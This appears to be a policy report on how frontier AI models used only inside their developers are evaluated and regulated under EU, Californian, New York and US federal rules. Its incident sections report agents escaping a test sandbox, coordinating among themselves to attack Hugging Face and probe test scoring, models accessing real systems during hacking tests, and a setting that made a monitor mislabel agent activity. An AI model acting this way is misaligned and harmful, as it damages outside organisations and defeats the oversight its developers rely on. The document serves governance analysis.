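The evaluators would assess how well the company monitors its internal agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned throughout their lifecycle. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and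 serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. As this kind of assessment matures, the worst problems should go to a government body if everything else fails.

Two small trials had taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The employee found that changing a single setting could make the system mislabel internal agents' activity and so become much less likely to monitor them. METR thought an outsider who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this.

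That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic began a longer arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has "employee-like access" and will publish its results. The company says it granted this access because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, since some of it could help attackers or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

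Evaluators who are already inside the company when staff start using a model could notice problems much sooner than evaluators running a release test. But GovAI's proposal gives them no power to delay internal use, and the company would still decide what to do about their findings.

### What earlier testing costs

A company that tests an unfinished model has to test it again later, because further training can remove a fault that the early test found or add a dangerous ability that it did not find.

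Testing can also do harm. Evaluators often turn off safeguards, and an early version may behave worse than the finished one. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a hacking test. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

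Government testers have had similar trouble. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

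Earlier and deeper access also exposes more secrets. Attackers might steal remote evaluators' login details and, in the worst case, take the weights or plant a hidden fault in the model. Evaluators who work in the office avoid some of that danger but are likely to overhear things they don't need to know. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests company laptops, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

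The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could treat an AI evaluator's notes the same way. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in.

Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

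How long testing delays a model depends on who does it. Anthropic's own check of Mythos Preview took a day, whereas METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff first used it, so a three-week outside test before internal use would have taken up half of that time. The few organisations qualified to do this work would have to drop other projects. But OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

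Finally, results go out of date quickly. METR's 2026 assessments appeared between a few weeks and almost four months after the period they described:

| What METR assessed | Main evidence | Period covered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents at four companies | Internal models and non-public information | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May |
| Misalignment at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Models as of 15 July | 20 October |
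| Risks from automated research at Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Models as of 15 July | 5 November |
| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | October | 5 November |

Both reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out after the company had announced newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September. The October assessment was much more current, which suggests that evaluators with continuing access could keep up better, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from that assessment.

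## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that only its developer uses?

The EU AI Act probably covers most frontier models that companies use only internally, at least once staff in the EU rely on them for real work. But there is a serious argument that it does not, and no court has ruled on the question.

The answer depends largely on two terms from product law. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or model available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, for its intended purpose, to someone else or "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)). A bank that builds software to rank job applicants and uses it only for its own hiring has therefore put it into service, even without selling it.

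### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds what people need to use it, such as an interface, tools and access to files. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing them on the market.

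The difference matters because the Act sets different duties for systems and models. The duties for a system depend mostly on its use. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, with exceptions for some systems that only help people prepare a decision. Writing code and running AI experiments are not on the high-risk list, so treating an internal research agent purely as a system would impose few duties on its developer.

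The Act's duties aimed at dangerous capabilities apply to models, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, including adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A company with an unreleased model needs to know whether it owes these duties.

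### The argument for covering internal use

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, gives the fullest version of the argument. A bare model is not much use, so a company that wants its staff to work with one first builds it into a system with tools and permissions. By making that system available to staff, the company supplies it for its own use and so puts it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. The model duties would then apply, even though the company has no customers for the model. Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning and think it would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work.

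A more direct argument is that a company could place a model on the market just by giving it to its own employees. The EU's official guide to its product rules explains commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and a separate 2023 EU regulation uses a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which is a good reason to doubt it.

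Pistillo also objects that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would apply to an internal tool built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not to an agent built on the company's most capable one. That would be odd for a law that singles out systemic risk, but not absurd, since the Act's rules for general-purpose models are in some ways lighter than its rules for systems.

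The Act applies only if there is some connection to the EU. If engineers in Dublin can use an American company's internal coding agent, the company is arguably supplying it for its own use in the EU. The Act also applies to "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, and this could include the company itself. Even if only staff in California use the agent, the Act could apply if colleagues in the EU use its output, such as the results of its experiments. But that provision refers to systems, and it is less clear that it also triggers the duties on models. A company might be able to stay outside the Act by denying its European offices access to its newest models.

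### The argument against

The contrary argument is closer to the text of the Act's articles. Article 2(1)(a) covers putting AI systems into service but does not mention putting general-purpose models into service, and lawmakers presumably omitted this deliberately. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market.

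Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the Act defines the "provider" of a model as someone who places it on the market. The duties to document, test and secure a model fall on its provider, so a company that never releases a model may not have those duties. The commentary considers it debatable whether they applied to OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and had no plans to release them.

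Pistillo's main argument also depends on a recital, Recital 97. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on this rule to dismiss a loosely worded exemption for researchers in Recital 109, and an AI company could use it against Recital 97. One could reply that Recital 97 does not contradict any article and only explains what counts as placing a model on the market, a term the articles leave vague. I find this reply more convincing, but a court could reasonably see Recital 97 as adding a second trigger that lawmakers left out of the articles.

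Recital 97 also supports Pistillo's view only in part. Under its next sentence, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. But the recital then states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Practically every frontier model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, so the exception may not help the companies that would most like to use it. Those companies could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that would apply anyway.

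### What the Commission's guidelines add

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) support covering a model that only its developer uses, but only under certain conditions. Most of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, are ordinary kinds of release, such as offering a model through an API, a download or a chatbot. The last example is using a model for internal processes. Pistillo quotes this example in shortened form, but the Commission limits it to the same two cases as Recital 97, where the process is essential to a product or service for third parties or where it affects people's rights.

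A model that writes most of the code for a company's products would probably meet the first condition, and one that ranks the company's job applicants would meet the second. A model that only designs experiments for a future model is harder to classify, because no customer is getting anything from it yet. This uncertainty is awkward because automated AI research is one of the internal uses that worry people most.

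The Commission's guidelines also count everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. A company that has already released one version would find it hard to argue that a more powerful internal version from the same run is a separate, unreleased model. The dispute therefore mainly concerns models from a new run from which the company has released nothing.

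The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) concludes that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". This seems right as practical advice, whatever a court eventually decides, because the Commission can fine them.

### The exemption for scientific research

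A model that the Act would otherwise cover may be exempt as research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. The exemption can last for as long as the company uses the model, so a broad reading could exempt much internal use.

Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly. On this reading, the word "sole" rules out a model that is also used for other work, and "specifically developed" seems to rule out a general-purpose model that a company later assigns to research. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model is put into service or goes on sale.

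Suppose researchers train a small model with a hidden fault to test whether safety training removes the fault. If they keep the model in a laboratory and use it for nothing else, it would be exempt from the Act. A model used to find better ways to train the company's next commercial model would not be exempt, even if all its users are scientists, because that work is aimed at a product.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's rules on chemicals. Those rules define scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. For AI, the equivalent would be to consider the project's size and purpose.

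Neither factor works very well. Pistillo points out that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, does pure science on an enormous scale. The EU's data protection law also takes a broad view of scientific research, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is little better, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. It is also unclear how the exemption applies when a company puts an ordinary general-purpose model into a system built purely for science, since the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models" and only the system was made for research.

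### The exemption for work before release or use

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Unlike the exemption for scientific research, this exemption covers commercial work, but it ends when the model goes into use.

Before Anthropic let staff use Claude Mythos Preview, it ran a 24-hour check, which is the kind of testing that Article 2(8) exempts. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption would have ended when staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, if some of them were in the EU. The contrary reading is that putting into service is irrelevant to general-purpose models, so the exemption would last until the model was placed on the market.

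Even on Pistillo's reading, it can be hard to tell which day the exemption ends. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview while staff used it, and a company in that position could describe weeks of internal use as testing. Pistillo also leaves open whether the exemption covers all of pretraining and later training or only part of it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect reliable data and check that the system complies with the law. For example, the exemption lets a company test hiring software on invented applications, but not on real applicants. A trial on real applicants has to meet separate conditions for high-risk systems, which generally include an approved test plan and the informed consent of the people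 involved. A trial that meets these conditions does not count as putting the system into service.

These rules fit planned trials of hiring or credit software better than tests of a frontier model's hacking ability. An agent that breaks out of a simulated environment has real effects, even though the company did not plan a real-world test. In Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the Act covers models that escape a test as an open question.

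### Duties that begin before release

A company may have to tell the Commission about a powerful model before releasing it. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition, because they book computing power well in advance. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ operations already knows that it will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission's guidelines call for an estimate before the main pretraining run starts.

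In principle, the EU should learn of a frontier model months before its release and perhaps before it exists. But Article 52 applies to the "relevant provider", so the duty to notify again depends on who counts as a provider. A company that intends to sell the model has little excuse for not notifying, but one that intends to keep it in-house could claim that it will never be the model's provider. If the Commission hears about the model some other way, it can designate the model as having systemic risk, though the company could raise the same objection.

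The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more detail on what companies should do before release. Signing it is voluntary and can help companies show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

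As part of the lifecycle assessment, signatories must evaluate the model again when certain things change, such as the computing power used to train or run it, or the tools it can access. They must also consider whether the model could automate AI research, which the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. Each company sets its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, so it could decide that a model needs fewer safeguards while only employees have access.

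The Act exempts development, while the Code regulates it. Pistillo argues that the two are compatible because whether the Act covers a model is a separate question from when the duties on a covered model begin. If a company releases a model, the Commission can ask how the company managed the risks during training. If the model stays inside the company, the company's duty to have managed those risks depends on whether internal use brought the model under the Act.

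Incident reporting can also begin before release. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Code extends reporting across the model's whole lifecycle and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's own definition lists harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, so it is less clear when a breach would qualify under the Act.

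OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report it but may not require companies to report similar incidents in future. A company unsure whether it must report could do so anyway with little legal risk.

The Code's most informative document is the Model Report, which signatories usually don't have to give the AI Office until they place a model on the market. The report must include evaluation results, the safeguards, and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The company must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially.

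Kwon and Casper point out that when a model stays internal, regulators mainly see the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how it manages risk across its models. They may also hear about a serious incident. They could therefore know that a company has a procedure for testing dangerous models without knowing what its newest model can do. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should also be due when that use begins, but a company that rejects this reading is unlikely to volunteer one.

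### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its power over a model that will never be released depends on how the dispute over the Act's scope is resolved.

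The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, did not settle that dispute. It delayed some duties, simplified rules for smaller firms and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*), but it left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time.

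| Duty | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover purely internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | Eight bans in effect since February 2025; a ninth takes effect this month | Yes, where the ban covers use or putting into service |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Delayed by the omnibus; listed uses from December 2027 | Yes, through "own use" |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed |
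| Notification, risk assessment and incident reporting for systemic-risk models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed |
| Model Report under the Code | Due from signatories at market placement | Only if internal use counts as placement |

The Act's duties on high-risk systems fairly clearly cover a company's own use of them, but because of the delay, those duties are still a year away. The duties on powerful models are enforceable now, though it is unclear whether they apply to internal use.

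The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, before any court had resolved this question. Constantin reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The requests therefore cover what companies do during testing, but they do not establish that the Act covers every model involved.

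In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission could not recall a model that had never left its developer, so it would have to rely on demanding information, testing the model, requiring safeguards and imposing fines.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still asking in November how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from civil society groups that month urged the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers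 declare. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect.

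## What counts as deployment in US state and federal law?

Under California and New York law, a company deploys a frontier model when it gives someone outside the company access to it. Both states define "deploy", so they avoid the EU's dispute over whether a company can put a model on the market just by using it internally. They regulate internal use separately and more lightly.

No federal statute does the same. A Senate bill would require developers to give the government information about their models. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that covers both training and deployment.

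### Deployment under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. Many of the act's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

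*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the act, defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. Giving a third party access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count.

By this definition, OpenAI did not deploy GPT-5 when it gave METR three weeks to test the model. Anthropic did deploy Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because its partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software. Earlier access for external pilot users of Mythos Preview is harder to classify, because a pilot can be both a test and useful work, and the answer depends on its "primary purpose". The act also doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a company deploys a model by sharing it with a subsidiary.

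A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators contributed. There is no waiting period, so the public may first read about a model's risks on the day it is released. The company does not have to publish a report on a model it keeps internal.

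The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" is much broader than its definition of deployment, covering risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. The risk must be that the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert help with weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Lawmakers therefore recognised that an unreleased model can be dangerous, but they addressed that danger through other duties.

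### Using a model "extensively internally"

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights, how it manages risks from internal use, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

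The act does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees with access, the number of agents running, the computing power they use, or how much of the company's work they do.

Suppose a company gives a new model to all 3,000 of its employees as a chatbot that cannot open files or run code. Five of its researchers also use the model to run 2,000 agents that have permission to change training code. The agents could certainly do more damage than the chatbot. If "extensively" refers to the number of people, the company needs to review the chatbot. If it refers to computing power, the agents probably matter more.

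Internal use can also spread gradually. Ten engineers might get the model on Monday, and other teams might ask for it over the following month. In that case, the company may never make the single decision the review is supposed to inform.

SB 53 leaves each company to settle these questions in its own framework and does not specify what a review involves. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly mandates particular tests. Either Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview or an hour-long meeting could be part of such a review.

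California requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only for that one risk. The word "including" suggests that California expects more, such as a plan for employees who misuse an internal model. OpenAI might answer that its other policies deal with this.

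SB 53 makes companies' own promises enforceable. If a company's framework promised to test every model before more than 100 employees could use it, and the company skipped the test, California's Attorney General could sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group.

This may discourage companies from making such specific promises, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one, such as a promise to review its safeguards "as appropriate". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

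By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The act does not require the department to reconsider "deploy" or to define "extensively", so the vagueness may last.

### What the state learns about internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through California's public records law. (Gluck describes them as part of the public transparency report, but the act keeps the two separate.)

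Three months is long enough for the whole period of internal use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to fall between two summaries.

The duty also covers only the assessments a company makes. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal risks, but the act sets no minimum frequency or depth, so a company that rarely assessed its internal models would have little to send.

The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to reject a summary or delay the internal use it describes. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the office some assurance that the summaries are honest, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

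Employees are another source of information, and the state has few other ways to learn about a risk that a company left out of its summary. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents", whether or not the model involved has been released, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

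### How California's rules became narrower

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the newer bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to assess the model before using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. That rule would have covered most everyday use of the model by the company's own staff, without anyone having to decide whether the use was extensive.

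A rule that applies before training has to identify the models it covers in advance. According to the committee, one version of SB 1047 did this partly by having the developer make a reasonable estimate of whether the computing power for training would cost more than $100 million at the cloud prices in effect when training began. SB 53 uses the developer's intentions for a similar purpose, but only to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

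SB 53 lost several provisions in the legislature. The bill originally required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models. By September 2025, lawmakers had replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, one of several changes that the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

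There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, since a company may tell the state about weaknesses it would want to keep from attackers or competitors. But outside researchers cannot correct a risk assessment they never see, and the act does not require the state to have its own experts check the assessment. Independent audits could have made up for some of this missing review.

### New York's RAISE Act

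New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes most of its text from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of "deploy" and its phrase about using a model "extensively internally", again without defining "extensively". It differs from California's law mainly in what companies must tell the state and when.

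| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of having good reason to believe so |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
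| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

The registration rule applies at an earlier stage than anything in SB 53. A large developer may not "develop" a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact details, and includes nothing about the models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a small sum for a frontier developer.

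The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. An internal model that engineers use in a Manhattan office probably counts as operating in New York, even if the company trained it elsewhere and never releases it.

New York's 72-hour limit is much stricter than California's 15 days, particularly because New York does not let a company wait until it is certain that an incident has occurred. In both states, a company has 24 hours to alert the authorities if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines start only when the company learns of the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's systems during a test. A shorter deadline would not have shortened that delay, whether or not the incident met the legal definition.

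New York's office also has more power than California's over reporting on internal use. It can refuse a company's proposed schedule for the summaries and pass them to other government bodies. It can write rules to implement the act and consider requiring further reports. It could plausibly use its rulemaking power to define "extensively", perhaps by setting a number of users or agents. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

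### What a useful internal-use report would contain

Neither state specifies what a good summary of internal risk looks like. In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting standard that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for the safety and evaluation teams who would write the reports, but regulators and auditors could use it to judge the reports.

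Their most important proposal is that a developer should write a new report whenever it deploys a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally. Under this rule, Anthropic would have written one for Mythos Preview in February 2026 instead of waiting for the next quarterly summary. The rule also avoids having to decide when use becomes extensive, because a powerful model could need a report even if only a small team had access. The company would still have to judge what counts as "substantially" more capable or riskier.

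IAPS also wants each report to argue that the model is safe to deploy internally, describing the safeguards and any remaining risk. Such a report would resemble a safety case, whereas a company could satisfy the states' rules with just a summary of its test results.

To support the argument, the company would report a set of indicators for each combination of threat and risk factor. For the threat of an insider misusing the model, IAPS suggests that companies send most of the indicators only to regulators, presumably because publishing them could help a dishonest employee. The other indicators could go into a public summary, although neither state requires one for internal use.

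IAPS says a report can generally concentrate on the company's most capable or highest-risk internal model, to keep the work manageable. That makes sense if the riskiest model is easy to identify, but it might not be if an older model has far more access to the company's systems than the newest one.

### The federal bill on AI risk

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a programme at the US Department of Energy to evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. This duty would apply whether or not a system had been released, so the department could request the weights of a model that only the developer's staff used.

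The bill also bans developers from deploying a system if they have not complied, but deployment here means providing access outside "the custody of the developer". A company that refused to hand over its weights could therefore keep using the model internally without breaking the ban. It would still violate its duty to cooperate, for which the bill sets fines of at least $1 million a day.

"Custody" may not mean quite the same thing as California's "third party". A contractor who uses a model on the developer's own computers is arguably a third party, but the model has not clearly left the developer's custody. The bill would need a clearer definition to settle cases like this.

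Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its prospects looked poor in September 2026, when Congress was at an impasse over AI and Trump still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### The federal self-regulatory framework

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements instead, including one tied to release. A federal order asks companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before they reach the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised a framework for testing these models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't easily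 tell how long before release a company should share a model, or whether the request covers models the company doesn't plan to release.

The administration also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for leading AI developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. That plan stalled, and on 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, under which each company is responsible for its own controls.

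The Joint Commitment applies even before a model is released. As quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, it commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also make sure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.

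A company would seem to have only a weak argument that "deployment" here means release, as it does in California, and that a finished model used only by staff is in neither development nor deployment. Companies often continue training a model while staff use it, and part of the pressure for the agreement came from incidents involving internal models, such as the Hugging Face attack.

Under the other commitments, each company must have an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems, and an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses them. A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives reports from both. The auditor determines whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as the company meant them to.

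The Joint Commitment therefore starts earlier than the main duties in SB 53, but it is much harder to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Under SB 53, California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework.

The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These are calendar dates, so they apply whether a company's newest model is still in training, in use by staff or already on sale.

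## Is an agent in a test sandbox deployed?

Under most definitions, an agent in a test sandbox is not deployed. It has no outside users and does no useful work for its developer, so running the test is part of development. But this assumes that the agent stays in the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox during a hacking test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

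### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and on a research model available only inside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. The research model drove most of the activity. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that 95% of the agents ran on it.

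OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, with no access to the internet. That isolation failed on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in on 20 July, and announced this on 21 July.

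OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers to the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

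The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No injuries were reported. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did not improve their test scores.

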